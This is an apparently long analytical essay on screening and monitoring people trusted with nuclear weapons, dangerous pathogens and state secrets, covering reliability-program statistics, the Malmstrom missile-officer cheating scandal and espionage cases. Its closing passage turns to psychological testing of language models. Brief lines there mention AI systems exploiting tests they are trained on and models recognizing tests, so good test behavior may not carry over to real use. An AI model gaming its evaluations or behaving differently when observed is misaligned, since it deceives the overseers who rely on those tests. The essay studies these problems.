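An examination that follows a warning sign starts from a higher base rate of problems, so a bad result is more likely to be correct. Polygraphs are more useful in criminal investigations than in routine screening for the same reason. The military's approach therefore makes sense as long as warning signs reach someone who can order an examination. The Department of Energy interviews members every year whether or not there are warning signs, but this approach depends on members being candid with the interviewer. Comparing misconduct in the two programs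 might show which approach works better, but the jobs differ and serious incidents are rare.

### Reading the removal figures

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published the military program's figures for 1975 to 1990.

| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
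| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period, the program removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the removals and alcohol abuse for about 10 percent. Another 20 percent were for mental, physical or character traits that might make someone unreliable, and 16 percent followed courts-martial, serious convictions or contempt for the law. Most of the rest were for poor attitude or negligence.

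A high removal rate can mean that supervisors are alert, or that the entry screen let in too many unsuitable people. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, since it might reflect better recruits or supervisors who had stopped looking. Abrams found no evidence that monitoring had become lax and thought the main cause of the decline was the military's "zero tolerance" drug policy of 1981, with its widespread urine tests. Removals for drugs fell while removals for alcohol rose, which fits his explanation. But the overall rate stayed close to 5 percent until 1983, so either the policy took a few years to work or something else contributed.

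The removal rate is the share of members who are unsafe multiplied by the share of those whom the program catches. A removal rate of 3 percent a year could mean that 3.75 percent of members were unsafe and the program caught four-fifths of them, or that 15 percent were unsafe and it caught one-fifth.

The 1990 figures count people the program removed over the course of a year, some of whom had only a bad attitude. They therefore don't support Abrams's conclusion that the nuclear forces still contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. The true number could also have been higher, because the figures leave out everyone the program missed.

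In an anonymous 1980 survey, 27 percent of US military personnel said they had used drugs in the past 30 days. Members of the reliability program probably used drugs less, because they had been through extra screening. But even if their rate was only a third as high, 9 percent of them would have used drugs in a single month. The program removed only 4.7 percent of its members that whole year, for all reasons, so it probably missed a lot of drug use in the years before widespread testing.

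Removals don't necessarily mean that the entry screen failed, because nuclear work can wear people down, and someone who was fit for duty at certification could be unfit two years later. Abrams reported in 1986 that missile crews spent up to a year of a four-year tour in underground launch centers. Submarine crews lived on an 18-hour cycle that the human body can't adjust to, and many had trouble sleeping or became emotionally disturbed.

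Still, the entry standards were vague. GAO examined 54 personnel files at one site and found six people who had used drugs before joining. One had told medical staff that he had smoked marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. The certifying officials hadn't recorded in the files why they accepted these people. Smoking marijuana as a teenager is weak evidence that someone will mishandle a warhead, but without written reasons nobody could check whether officials were applying the same standard to everyone.

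### What colleagues knew

In 1982 congressional investigators described four soldiers who sold marijuana in an Army nuclear missile battalion. The couple who ran the business said 125 other people in the unit used drugs. Twenty-three of the people involved belonged to the reliability program, and they stayed in it because the Army lacked hard evidence for denying them clearances. In Germany, authorities arrested a nuclear weapons guard for smoking hashish while on guard duty.

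The best-known failures happened at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 members of the program looked after about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1989, an 18-year-old Marine shot himself while on guard in a tower at the weapons facility. He had talked about suicide for weeks and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. His fellow servicemen told investigators that they hadn't reported this because he was always "joking around".

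A year later Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on a missile submarine, shot and killed two crewmates. He then killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and finally killed himself. People who served with him knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and talked about being willing to kill. None of this reached the officials responsible for his certification. The Navy's investigation concluded that the program's continuing evaluation had clearly failed.

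In a third case, there may have been nothing to report. Tommy Metcalf belonged to the crew of another missile submarine and would have helped carry out an order to launch its 24 missiles. In July 1989 he suffocated an elderly couple in their home. The Navy reviewed his records and said it had found no problems with the screening.

Abrams wrote about Bangor because these cases happened so close together, so they can't show how common such violence was among nuclear personnel generally. But problems went unreported beyond Bangor too. A senior defense official told GAO that colleagues' reports rarely alerted supervisors to a problem, and that the rules at the time didn't require colleagues to report. GAO also found that some of the people running the program day to day had received no formal training. The Navy never reinvestigated its members, while the Army reinvestigated those in critical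 positions every five years.

The Pentagon then changed the rules. By 2006 members had to monitor themselves and their colleagues 24 hours a day, and failing to do so could cast doubt on their own reliability. That gives people a reason to speak up early, but someone who has already kept quiet for months has a reason to stay quiet, because a late report would reveal the delay.

These cases support the argument for continuing to check people for changes after they are admitted, but they also show that such checks are of little use when those who notice a change don't report it.

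### Bruce Ivins

The Army also failed to act on the troubling psychiatric history of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines in its biological weapons defense research at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department eventually concluded that Ivins had mailed the spores. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tried the case.

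With a judge's permission, a panel made up mainly of psychiatrists studied his medical records. It reported in 2010 that his history should have disqualified him from the security clearance he needed for his work with anthrax. He had been mentally ill for many years and had broken into the houses of a college sorority he was obsessed with. The panel said the Army could have found disqualifying information in his medical records if anyone had followed up.

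The evidence against Ivins is not conclusive. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his laboratory, partly through genetic tests. In 2011 the National Research Council found this link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

If the panel was right about the records, the Army's screening failed whether or not Ivins mailed the letters, because the Army gave dangerous germs to a man whom its own standards should have excluded. But the panel knew he was the main suspect when it read his file, and a troubled history looks more ominous in hindsight. A fairer test would be to mix his file with those of other Fort Detrick scientists, remove the names, and ask reviewers which scientists they would reject.

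### Two-person rules and locks

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security at Harvard and Stanford, drew lessons from cases like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn organizations not to rely on any single safeguard, and not to assume that background checks will solve the problem or that staff will recognize and report warning signs. One of their examples is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 after colleagues had noticed his increasingly extreme views. Because Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which protection had failed, their guide shows how insiders succeed but not how often they do.

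Defenders of the reliability program can reply that the armed forces never relied on it alone. GAO described it as one of several programs that protect nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person present must be able to tell if the other does something unauthorized. U.S. Army rules from 2000 let a trainee near a weapon only under the direct supervision of two fully trained and certified people. The Department of Defense also forbids pairing two people who have only interim certification, which officials can grant before a background investigation is finished.

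Pairing people can greatly reduce the risk. If 3 percent of members are unsafe and commanders pair them at random, about one pair in 1,100 will have two unsafe people. If 15 percent are unsafe, about one pair in 44 will. The rule therefore works much better when screening has kept the number of unsafe people low.

The calculation also assumes that unsafe people aren't paired together more often than chance would predict. In a unit like the missile battalion where so many soldiers reportedly used drugs, both members of a pair might well be users, and neither would want to report the other. Two insiders can also plan something together, as two bodyguards of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi did when they assassinated her in 1984.

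Electronic locks protect against some of these plots, because even two determined people can't arm a locked weapon without the code. In 1986 the Navy's submarine missiles still lacked these locks, so the Navy had to rely more heavily on its crews.

None of the deaths at Bangor involved a nuclear weapon. This is consistent with the other safeguards having worked, but there is no sign that Drizpaul or Metcalf tried to misuse a nuclear weapon. The two-person rule and the locks did not protect the victims, who were at home, in crew quarters or in a shop.

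By 1991 the Pentagon described the reliability program as a peacetime measure that might be impractical in wartime. Unscreened people could therefore end up in control of nuclear weapons in a crisis, when these safeguards matter most.

### The program today

The basic design of these programs has changed little. The Department of Defense last amended its manual in May 2022 and made only administrative changes. The manual lets each service write separate reliability rules for the guards at nuclear sites, as long as they meet the department's general standards.

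The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires a drug test every calendar year for military members of the program and for troops who carry weapons under the department's rules on arming and the use of force. The document's stated aim is to help certifying officials decide more efficiently. Faster decisions may reduce the time reliable people spend suspended over minor medical questions, but they don't make a colleague more likely to report a friend. In 2014 the Air Force learned that certified missile officers had been helping one another cheat on their exams.

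## Why did certified nuclear officers cheat on their exams?

The officers cheated mainly because their commanders treated anything below a perfect score as a failure, and because colleagues saw sharing answers as a favor. Almost all of them could have passed without help. They held security clearances and reliability certification, which obliged them to report misconduct, yet the cheating went on for about two years without anyone reporting it.

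### Shared answers at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is one of three bases that operate the Air Force's land-based nuclear missiles. Its missile crews took three written exams a month, each with about 30 questions. PBS NewsHour's *Four librarians core nuclear cheating ring* reports that officers shared answers to exams on "emergency war orders", the messages about targeting and launching missiles.

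The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident. According to the Associated Press article *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, investigators were looking into illegal drug use by two officers in California, and messages on those officers' phones led them to officers at other bases, including Malmstrom. The investigators found exam answers on phones at Malmstrom.

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that one officer had sent answers to 16 others, and that 17 more had admitted at least knowing about it. It decertified all 34 and suspended their clearances, as Garamone reports in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*. By March the number under investigation had grown to 100, about half of the roughly 200 launch officers at the base, and the evidence went back to November 2011. Investigators cleared nine officers and confirmed misconduct by 79. Nine other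 cases stayed with criminal investigators, mostly because the officers might have mishandled classified information. The March figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014).

The breakdown of the 79 comes from Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*.

| What the officer did | Number of officers |
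|---|---|
| Received answers | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal* reported that in January commanders thought only about 40 of the 92 officers then under suspicion had cheated and the rest had probably just kept quiet. But 74 of the 79 had sent, received or asked for answers, though receiving an answer doesn't prove that an officer used it.

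The Air Force removed nine of the base's leaders, nearly the whole chain of command over the missile crews. Colonel Robert Stanley, who commanded the missile wing, resigned. Investigators found that none of them had taken part in the cheating. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) reports that 16 of the officers involved in misconduct lost pay and received reprimands, and that most of the others got milder penalties.

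### Why passing wasn't enough

The pass mark was 90 percent, so an officer could miss three questions out of 30. But commanders used the scores to rank officers, and promotions sometimes depended on the scores alone. Deborah Lee James, the civilian head of the Air Force, told reporters that these officers "didn't cheat to pass" but felt driven to score 100 percent.

The officers had reason to worry about passing with a mediocre grade. According to Air Force Magazine (2014), the Air Force took 17 launch officers off duty at Minot, another missile base, in April 2013 after they received a poor but passing grade in missile operations.

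Even a very good officer can't score 100 percent every time. Suppose an officer has a 97 percent chance of getting each question right. On a 30-question exam, that officer will pass about 99 percent of the time but get a perfect score only 40 percent of the time. The officer will get three perfect scores in the same month about once every 16 months.

After the cheating became public, the Air Force quickly retested its missile crews, and 97 of the first 100 passed, about the same rate as in earlier years. So probably few officers had needed to cheat to pass.

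The pressure had grown since 2007, when airmen moved nuclear weapons from Minot to another base without authorization and the Air Force responded with tougher inspections. Retired general Larry Welch and retired admiral John Harvey later led an independent review for the Department of Defense (2014). Troops told them that fear of failing an inspection often influenced commanders more than readiness for the mission did. Many current and former officers told Lowther that the closer oversight, without enough staff to do the work, had helped motivate the cheating.

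### Stolen exams at Charleston

The Navy had a longer-running cheating problem at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to operate the reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers. Instructors there cheated on the exam for qualifying as engineering watch supervisors. Without that qualification they could not become chief petty officers, a senior enlisted rank, and some had bought homes in Charleston while they worked toward it. These sailors had no responsibility for nuclear weapons, so their cheating isn't evidence against the weapons reliability program.

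Sometime before 2007, someone took all five versions of the exam, with the answers, from a Navy computer. Sailors passed the files around on discs and thumb drives and by personal email, and told each candidate which version to expect (Burns, 2014, *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*). The site used the five versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004.

The cheating ring lasted at least seven years. Investigators implicated 78 sailors. The Navy expelled 34 of them and cleared 32. It suspended the punishment of two minor participants, and in August 2014 it was still investigating the other ten, the suspected ringleaders, for possible crimes. The 46 sailors it did not clear were about 15 percent of the site's 300 or so instructors, but the Navy believed the cheating happened in just one unit, so the share in that unit was probably higher.

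The ring ended when a sailor told his superiors about it on February 2, 2014, a few weeks after the news from Malmstrom. According to the Navy's report, that news had made him worried enough about being caught "to outweigh the group behavior of his peers". The accused sailors told Admiral John Richardson, who ran the Navy's reactor program, that they had seen little risk of getting caught.

Routine supervision exposed neither cheating ring. PBS NewsHour's *Cheating nuclear force rated thoroughly professional 2013* reports that a review in April 2013 gave the nuclear force a positive rating. These examiners missed the cheating for years even though dozens of people knew about it, which is relevant to the dispute over whether examiners can detect concealment.

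### A few bad officers or a bad setting

At the U.S. Air Force briefing in March, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, whose command ran the missile bases, blamed a culture that demanded perfection. He also said the cheating probably would never have happened without four officers at the center of the ring, three of whom were under investigation for drugs.

If he was right about the four, better screening or monitoring might have prevented the scandal. A reliability program with mandatory drug tests ought to catch drug users, and one officer with a phone can send answers to dozens of others at once. But what the four did can't explain why so many colleagues accepted the answers and nobody reported them.

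Investigators found evidence that instructors at the missile training school had "conditioned" students to expect help on tests once they reached their bases, according to the investigation report quoted by the Associated Press. In the investigators' survey of missile officers, 60.2 percent agreed at least somewhat that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behavior. That phrase could cover things other than cheating, but one crew member said that cheating had gone on for years while leaders pretended it wasn't happening.

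About 40 percent of Malmstrom's launch officers took part in the cheating or kept quiet about it, a share that individual character alone can hardly explain. If the screening had a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, like the imaginary test for spies, 76 percent of candidates would have to have been dishonest for 40 percent of those who passed to be dishonest. More likely, the screening barely measured this kind of honesty, and many ordinary young officers will accept an answer from a friend when their careers depend on it and others are doing the same.

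That doesn't mean most people would cheat. Investigators did not implicate about half of Malmstrom's launch officers, who worked under the same pressure. They also found no cheating at the other two missile bases, where commanders demanded perfection too. But this isn't good evidence for blaming individuals, because investigators didn't look equally hard everywhere. Phone searches had exposed the ring at Malmstrom. At the other bases, the Air Force relied mainly on focus groups and on asking crew members to declare anything that might disqualify them, a duty that officers at Malmstrom had ignored for two years.

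Nobody at Malmstrom reported the cheating ring, partly because most of the officers who knew about it had accepted answers, so reporting it would have meant confessing. Reliability programs depend on bystanders to report misconduct, and only five of the 79 officers were bystanders.

Shared misconduct would also weaken the two-person rule. If 79 of 200 officers are involved in misconduct and commanders pair all 200 at random, both officers will be involved in about 15 percent of the pairs. Sharing exam answers is far less serious than misusing a missile, but the same calculation applies to any misconduct that spreads through a unit.

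### What the Air Force and Navy changed

The Air Force first switched the monthly exams from a 100-point scale to pass or fail. It then replaced them with an extra session in a launch-center simulator, where crews could make mistakes without risking removal from duty. Richardson said he was taking steps to reduce the pressure on instructors at Charleston and strengthen ethics training.

The Air Force also set up the Force Improvement Program, in which junior airmen interviewed their colleagues and proposed changes. By February 2015, the Air Force had adopted or was adopting 98 percent of the program's more than 300 recommendations. It shifted $160 million to the missile force, some of which paid for new trucks and repairs to launch centers.

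Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, had ordered two wider reviews, the one by Welch and Harvey and another inside the department. He announced the results in November 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel announces nuclear overhaul* reports that the department planned to increase its nuclear budget, then $15 billion to $16 billion, by 10 percent in each of the next five years. The internal review remains classified, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) describes problems that were widely known in the field but that nobody had reported to leaders.

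There is little evidence on whether these reforms made anyone more honest. Lowther returned to the three missile bases a year later, interviewed more than 50 people and found dramatic changes. But he had served on the original investigation team, and the number of recommendations adopted does not measure honesty. The Air Force also dropped the monthly exams, so nobody can compare cheating on them before and after the reforms.

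Cheating has continued elsewhere in the armed forces. Two sailors caught faking fitness scores on their first day at the Navy's nuclear school in Charleston said they had learned to do it at boot camp, according to Navy Times' *Report RDCs pushed recruits to cheat on boot camp PT* (2015). *'We're All Dirty'* (2016) reports that the Navy removed two leaders of a medical training institute that year over "pervasive" cheating.

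In 2025 dozens of Air Force Academy cadets admitted to cheating on a knowledge test or tolerating it, according to MOAA's *Air Force Academy Investigating Nearly 100 Cadets for Cheating, Honor Code Violations*. The medical institute and the academy are outside the nuclear force, so these cases don't show that the nuclear reforms failed. But many cadets tolerated cheating even though the academy's honor code forbids them to.

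### When a score decides a career

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it, and AI systems trained to score well on a test can also exploit the test. Suppose 40 of 100 officers cheat and always get perfect scores, while the other 60 are honest and have a 97 percent chance of getting each question right. In a typical month, about 44 officers will have three perfect scores, and 40 of them will be cheaters. The exams will still show that nearly everyone knows the job, but a commander who promotes people for perfect scores will mostly promote cheaters. The effect at Malmstrom was weaker because some officers cheated only once.

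An exam can also become harder and less relevant when people study honestly for it. Sailors told Welch and Harvey that if too many people passed, outside organizations would say the exam wasn't rigorous. So the Navy's examiners added obscure questions and made sailors memorize procedures that nobody should perform from memory.

Welch and Harvey found a similar problem in the reliability program. Inspectors checked its records so strictly that units spent enormous amounts of time making them flawless. The Department of Defense dropped most of the extra requirements, but Welch and Harvey found no commander who had ordered an end to the practice. Commanders let it continue because flawless records protected their units from criticism by inspectors. Welch and Harvey concluded that the program no longer served its purpose effectively.

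Pass-or-fail grading removes the reward for raising a score from 95 to 100 percent, so it suits officers who could pass anyway. It would have helped less at Charleston, where people had to qualify to be promoted. Changing the questions regularly would have made the stolen files there much less useful. An employer could also give some tests that don't affect anyone's career, so that people have little reason to cheat. Anonymous results would show how well a unit knows its job but, like the anonymous surveys of pilots, would not identify which people to remove.

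## Does watching cleared staff work better than screening them?

Watching cleared staff can find problems that entry screening can't, because most known American spies already held a clearance when they began spying. But nobody has measured whether this monitoring prevents betrayal. Information from outside the routine checks exposed three of the most damaging spies, much as it exposed the cheating at Malmstrom.

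### How a clearance works

RAND, a US research organization, divides the American clearance process into six steps. A candidate gets a conditional job offer, fills in a questionnaire and goes through an initial screening, which can lead to an interim clearance. A background investigation follows, and then an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. Those who pass enter continuous vetting, the government's current name for continuous evaluation.

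Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers. Each one lists facts that count against a person and facts that can outweigh them. For example, unpaid debts count against a person, but less so if the person lost a job and then dealt with the debts responsibly.

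The adjudicator weighs the 13 guidelines together without a formula, looking at the "whole person", including how serious and recent the conduct was, whether it is likely to happen again and how old the person was at the time. The adjudicator then makes an "overall common sense judgment", a phrase the military also uses for certifying nuclear personnel, and resolves any remaining doubt against the applicant.

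Psychologists have a small part in clearance decisions. An adjudicator should consult an approved mental health professional when there is evidence of a condition that could impair judgment or reliability, such as paranoid behavior or chronic lying. The evidence doesn't have to include a diagnosis, and adjudicators may not hold counseling alone against anyone. Under these guidelines, someone whose file raises no such concern can get a clearance without seeing a psychologist.

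The director of national intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, accepts that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs.

### When spies turned

The Defense Department set up a personnel security research center in 1986 because of John Walker's spy ring. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for that center, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses in that period. When they began, 138 held a security clearance and 62 did not; the status of the other nine is unknown.

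So about two-thirds had a clearance before they started spying, but some of those had agreed to spy before they got their most sensitive jobs. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes while she was a graduate student. It also recruited Kendall Myers, then told him to look for work with access to secrets, and he became a State Department analyst. Neither is on Herbig's list of people without a clearance, so the number who joined in good faith and turned later is probably somewhat below 138.

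The age data support the same conclusion. Of the 67 people who began after 1989, 34 were at least 40. A background check on someone in their twenties can't reveal debts, divorces or grievances that come in middle age.

This evidence is relevant to the dispute over how people and AI systems change after admission. If most offenders form the intent to offend only after they join, even a perfect test of their intentions on the day they join would miss most of them.

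Watching current staff also misses some offenders. Of the 62 offenders without a clearance, ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once seen, and two sold documents they had kept after losing access. Another 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, so monitoring could have detected them only through that person. The share of offenders without a clearance rose from 18 percent in the earliest group to 43 percent in the latest, partly because the authorities increasingly treated other offenses, such as breaking export controls, as espionage.

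### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Aldrich Ames had a long record of alcohol-related violations from before and after he joined the CIA, according to *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article by Shaw and Sellers in the agency's journal. He also lived far beyond his visible means. Graves recounts that a Senate committee found officials had missed, mishandled or explained away these warning signs. A financial investigation, reports from sources and an inquiry across several agencies finally exposed him.

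Robert Hanssen knew how the FBI looked for spies because he worked in its counterintelligence division. He hacked into his supervisor's computer to get sensitive information. Routine monitoring didn't catch him in more than two decades of spying. The FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source.

In 1985 Ana Montes traveled secretly to Cuba, where her training included practice polygraphs. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top expert on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years. In 1996 a colleague told a security official that he suspected her, but she admitted nothing in an interview. Four years later the official learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and passed on his suspicions. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

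Ames is the strongest example in favor of automated monitoring, since his bank and property records could have raised suspicion years earlier. Such records would reveal much less about someone who spied out of conviction. Of the offenders who began spying after 1989, 68 percent received no payment, so they had no unexplained wealth to find.

### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers set out a model of how an employee becomes a danger. People bring predispositions to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules or friends in a hostile group. Personal, professional or financial stress then acts on these predispositions. The person begins to behave in worrying ways, and the organization responds badly or not at all. The table shows how the model fits two of their cases. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave a huge collection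 of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. Aaron Alexis, who worked for a military contractor, shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013.

| Step | Manning | Alexis |
|---|---|---|
| Predispositions | Long-standing ties to hackers; once pulled a knife on her stepmother | Long history of psychological problems and arrests |
| Stressors | Family breakdown, bullying, lost jobs | Mental illness, money problems, a sense of discrimination |
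| Concerning behavior | Posted a video of a secure facility on YouTube; reacted violently to counseling | Told police that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body |
| Organization's response | The Army took away her weapon but not her access to secrets | Neither his employer nor the clearance authorities obtained the police records |

Shaw and Sellers think the Navy Yard attack would probably have been avoided if the employer or the clearance authorities had seen the police records on the gunman before he got the job. That assumes somebody would have acted on them. The Army already knew enough about Manning to plan her discharge, and it had ignored psychological advice not to deploy her.

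Jack Teixeira's superiors also had a warning. He worked on computer systems for the Air National Guard and posted classified documents in an online chat group. Before the FBI arrested him in April 2023, colleagues had seen him taking notes on intelligence reports. Superiors had told him to stop looking up material he didn't need for his work, but he kept his access.

In the critical-path model, a clumsy response can be worse than none. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he attacked its network, blaming the humiliating way security staff had treated him. In one study Shaw and Sellers cite, dismissed employees carried out more than 80 percent of the sabotage against information systems in critical infrastructure. An agency that withdraws someone's clearance therefore has to think about what that person can still damage.

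### Models built from people who got caught

Some of the figures supporting the model are hard to interpret because they lack a comparison group. A 2010 study found that 78 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict with colleagues, before they contacted a foreign government. Such experiences are also common among loyal employees, but without a comparison group we can't tell how common. If 60 percent of loyal employees had one over the same period, knowing about it would multiply the odds that someone is a spy by only 1.3, compared with 7.8 if 10 percent did.

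Another study found that 20 of 24 convicted spies had alcohol problems. Nine of the 20 said they drank more while they were spying, so in some cases the strain of spying may have caused the drinking.

Hindsight makes it easy to fit any case to the model. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", but after an arrest, investigators can find some flaw or setback in almost anyone's past. For example, Shaw and Sellers describe Montes as showing concerning behavior because she alienated colleagues and left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis, yet the model's developers later cited her as someone who could avoid notice.

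The developers have turned the model into a numerical score. It mostly adds up the warning signs with equal weights, though recent stress counts more than old stress. In a pilot study, employees with clean records averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders averaged 51.7.

The gap between 14.8 and 51.7 is large, but the averages don't show how many loyal people score as high as offenders. Known offenders have also been through a criminal investigation, which uncovers drinking, affairs and arguments that nobody would record about an ordinary employee. A fairer test would investigate both groups equally thoroughly and keep the scorers from knowing which people had offended. The developers call their results preliminary and want studies that follow people over time. Their company also sells training in how to use the model.

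SOFIT, a catalog of personal and organizational warning signs, relies instead on expert judgment. Experts rated how much each sign should worry an employer. Their concern about several signs together wasn't simply the sum of their concern about each one, and older signs worried them less. These ratings are useful for imitating an experienced analyst's judgment, but they show only what experts believe, and those beliefs come largely from cases in which someone got caught.

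Undetected spies may not show the warning signs found in detected ones. For instance, they may drink less and get along better with the boss. The critical-path developers accept that their model can miss such people. Shaw and Sellers say the ability to predict harmful acts by insiders is "not well established", and they recommend the model mainly for deciding which employees to investigate first.

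### From reinvestigations to alerts

Until recently, the US government reinvestigated cleared staff every five or ten years. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* explains that officials came to see this as inadequate when finances, technology and foreign espionage were changing quickly. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces the periodic checks with continuous vetting.

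In continuous vetting, computers search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and other public records for new information about enrolled staff. A match produces an alert. If the alert looks serious, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide what to do. They may help the person deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting clearance process still plagued by problems*. That article put the number under continuous vetting at over 3.8 million in 2024.

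GAO notes that officials had reported enrolling everyone in national security positions by January 2025. They have been slower with "public trust" staff, whose jobs carry responsibility but don't require access to secrets. The government meant to enroll all of them by September 2025 but had enrolled only 35 percent by early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which runs the reform, says it has greatly improved the government's ability to find and resolve problems. But it rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because agencies were adopting the changes too slowly.

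Meanwhile, the old periodic reinvestigations have nearly disappeared. Agencies requested 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 and 100 a year later. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most federal background investigations, stopped taking such requests in June 2026, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

If problems arise at random times, an agency that checks every five years will find them after two and a half years on average, and one that checks every ten years will find them after five. An instant alert from the new system would remove that delay. The actual reduction is smaller because staff and colleagues already report some problems. The government tracks the number and share of alerts that reveal something nobody had reported, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026).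 That share is a better measure of what the system adds than the total number of alerts.

Alerts are useful only if someone follows them up, and an alert that waits a year for investigation loses much of its advantage over a five-year check. The agency's backlog of investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026) attributes the increase to an influx of alerts that needed investigation. The agency has also had trouble contacting some of the people who triggered them.

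The government's figures may not be reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined records from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete. GAO has kept personnel vetting on its list of high-risk government programs since 2018, and the Pentagon has been building the computer system for it since 2016. In February 2026, GAO found that the project still had no reliable schedule (ExecutiveGov, *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program*).

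### The missing measurement

To show that continuous vetting affects espionage, researchers would have to compare how often cleared staff spy with and without it. More alerts and faster investigations don't prove that fewer people betray their employers. Most alerts concern matters like debts and arrests, and most people with debts never sell secrets.

Comparing spying rates before and after continuous vetting would take decades. Herbig's figures include 37 people with a clearance who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. Even if continuous vetting halved that rate, researchers would need at least 16 years of data from before the change and 16 from after it to distinguish the drop from chance. They would also have to wait for the spies to be caught. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, the fellow student who recruited Montes, about 30 years before prosecutors made the case against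 Velazquez public.

Researchers could study lesser offenses sooner. Security violations are much more common than espionage, and agencies enrolled their staff in monitoring at different times, so researchers might be able to compare early and late adopters. But monitoring uncovers violations that used to go unnoticed, so the recorded number could rise even if the true number fell.

Automated checks also miss much of what colleagues can see. Paul Martin argues in RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* that software can spot someone copying files without permission but picks up little about people who work away from a computer. Colleagues and managers are often the best people to notice a problem, or the only ones who can. Martin warns that some published lists of warning signs seem to rest on "little more than guesswork". He still wants continuous evaluation, which he described in 2025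 as "largely aspirational". In Britain, officials need to formally review an ordinary security clearance only once every ten years.

### Privacy and morale

Continuous vetting lets an employer keep watching the debts and legal troubles of millions of people, nearly all of them loyal. Its defenders can reply that cleared staff agreed to checks on such records when they applied, and that the old reinvestigations looked at much of the same information. That reply justifies which records the government checks better than it justifies how often it checks them. Someone halfway through a career also can't easily refuse the checks.

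Monitoring might also create the resentment it is supposed to detect. Martin notes that staff can see personnel security as intrusive and untrusting. In 2023 Britain's protective security authority redefined "insider" to include everyone in the workforce. Martin finds the logic faultless but worries that careless use of the term would give staff the impression that no one can be trusted. He suggests presenting security as a way to build trust between an organization and its people, though he cites no trial showing that this works.

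A better reply is that finding a problem early lets the employer help. Under the adjudicative guidelines, financial counseling, repayment plans and voluntary treatment count in a person's favor, so someone who deals with a debt or a drinking problem has a good chance of staying. But staff have to believe this. Many airline pilots hide symptoms from their doctors because they expect honesty to end their careers. Agencies could look for the same effect by comparing how often staff reported their own problems before and after enrollment. A fall would suggest that people were hiding more, but a rise might only mean that they expected the computer to detect their problems anyway.

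## Do psychological tests of language models predict their behavior?

Personality questionnaires designed for people predict almost nothing about how a language model will behave, although models answer them very consistently. Questions about a specific behavior predict it better, but often only if the model answers them in the same conversation where testers then observe it. Models can also recognize many tests as tests, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use.

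### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A tester sends the model a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and asks it to rate its agreement from 1 to 5. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The tester therefore repeats the request many times, each in a new conversation, and averages the answers. Some testers also reverse the order of the options, because the order can change a model's answer.

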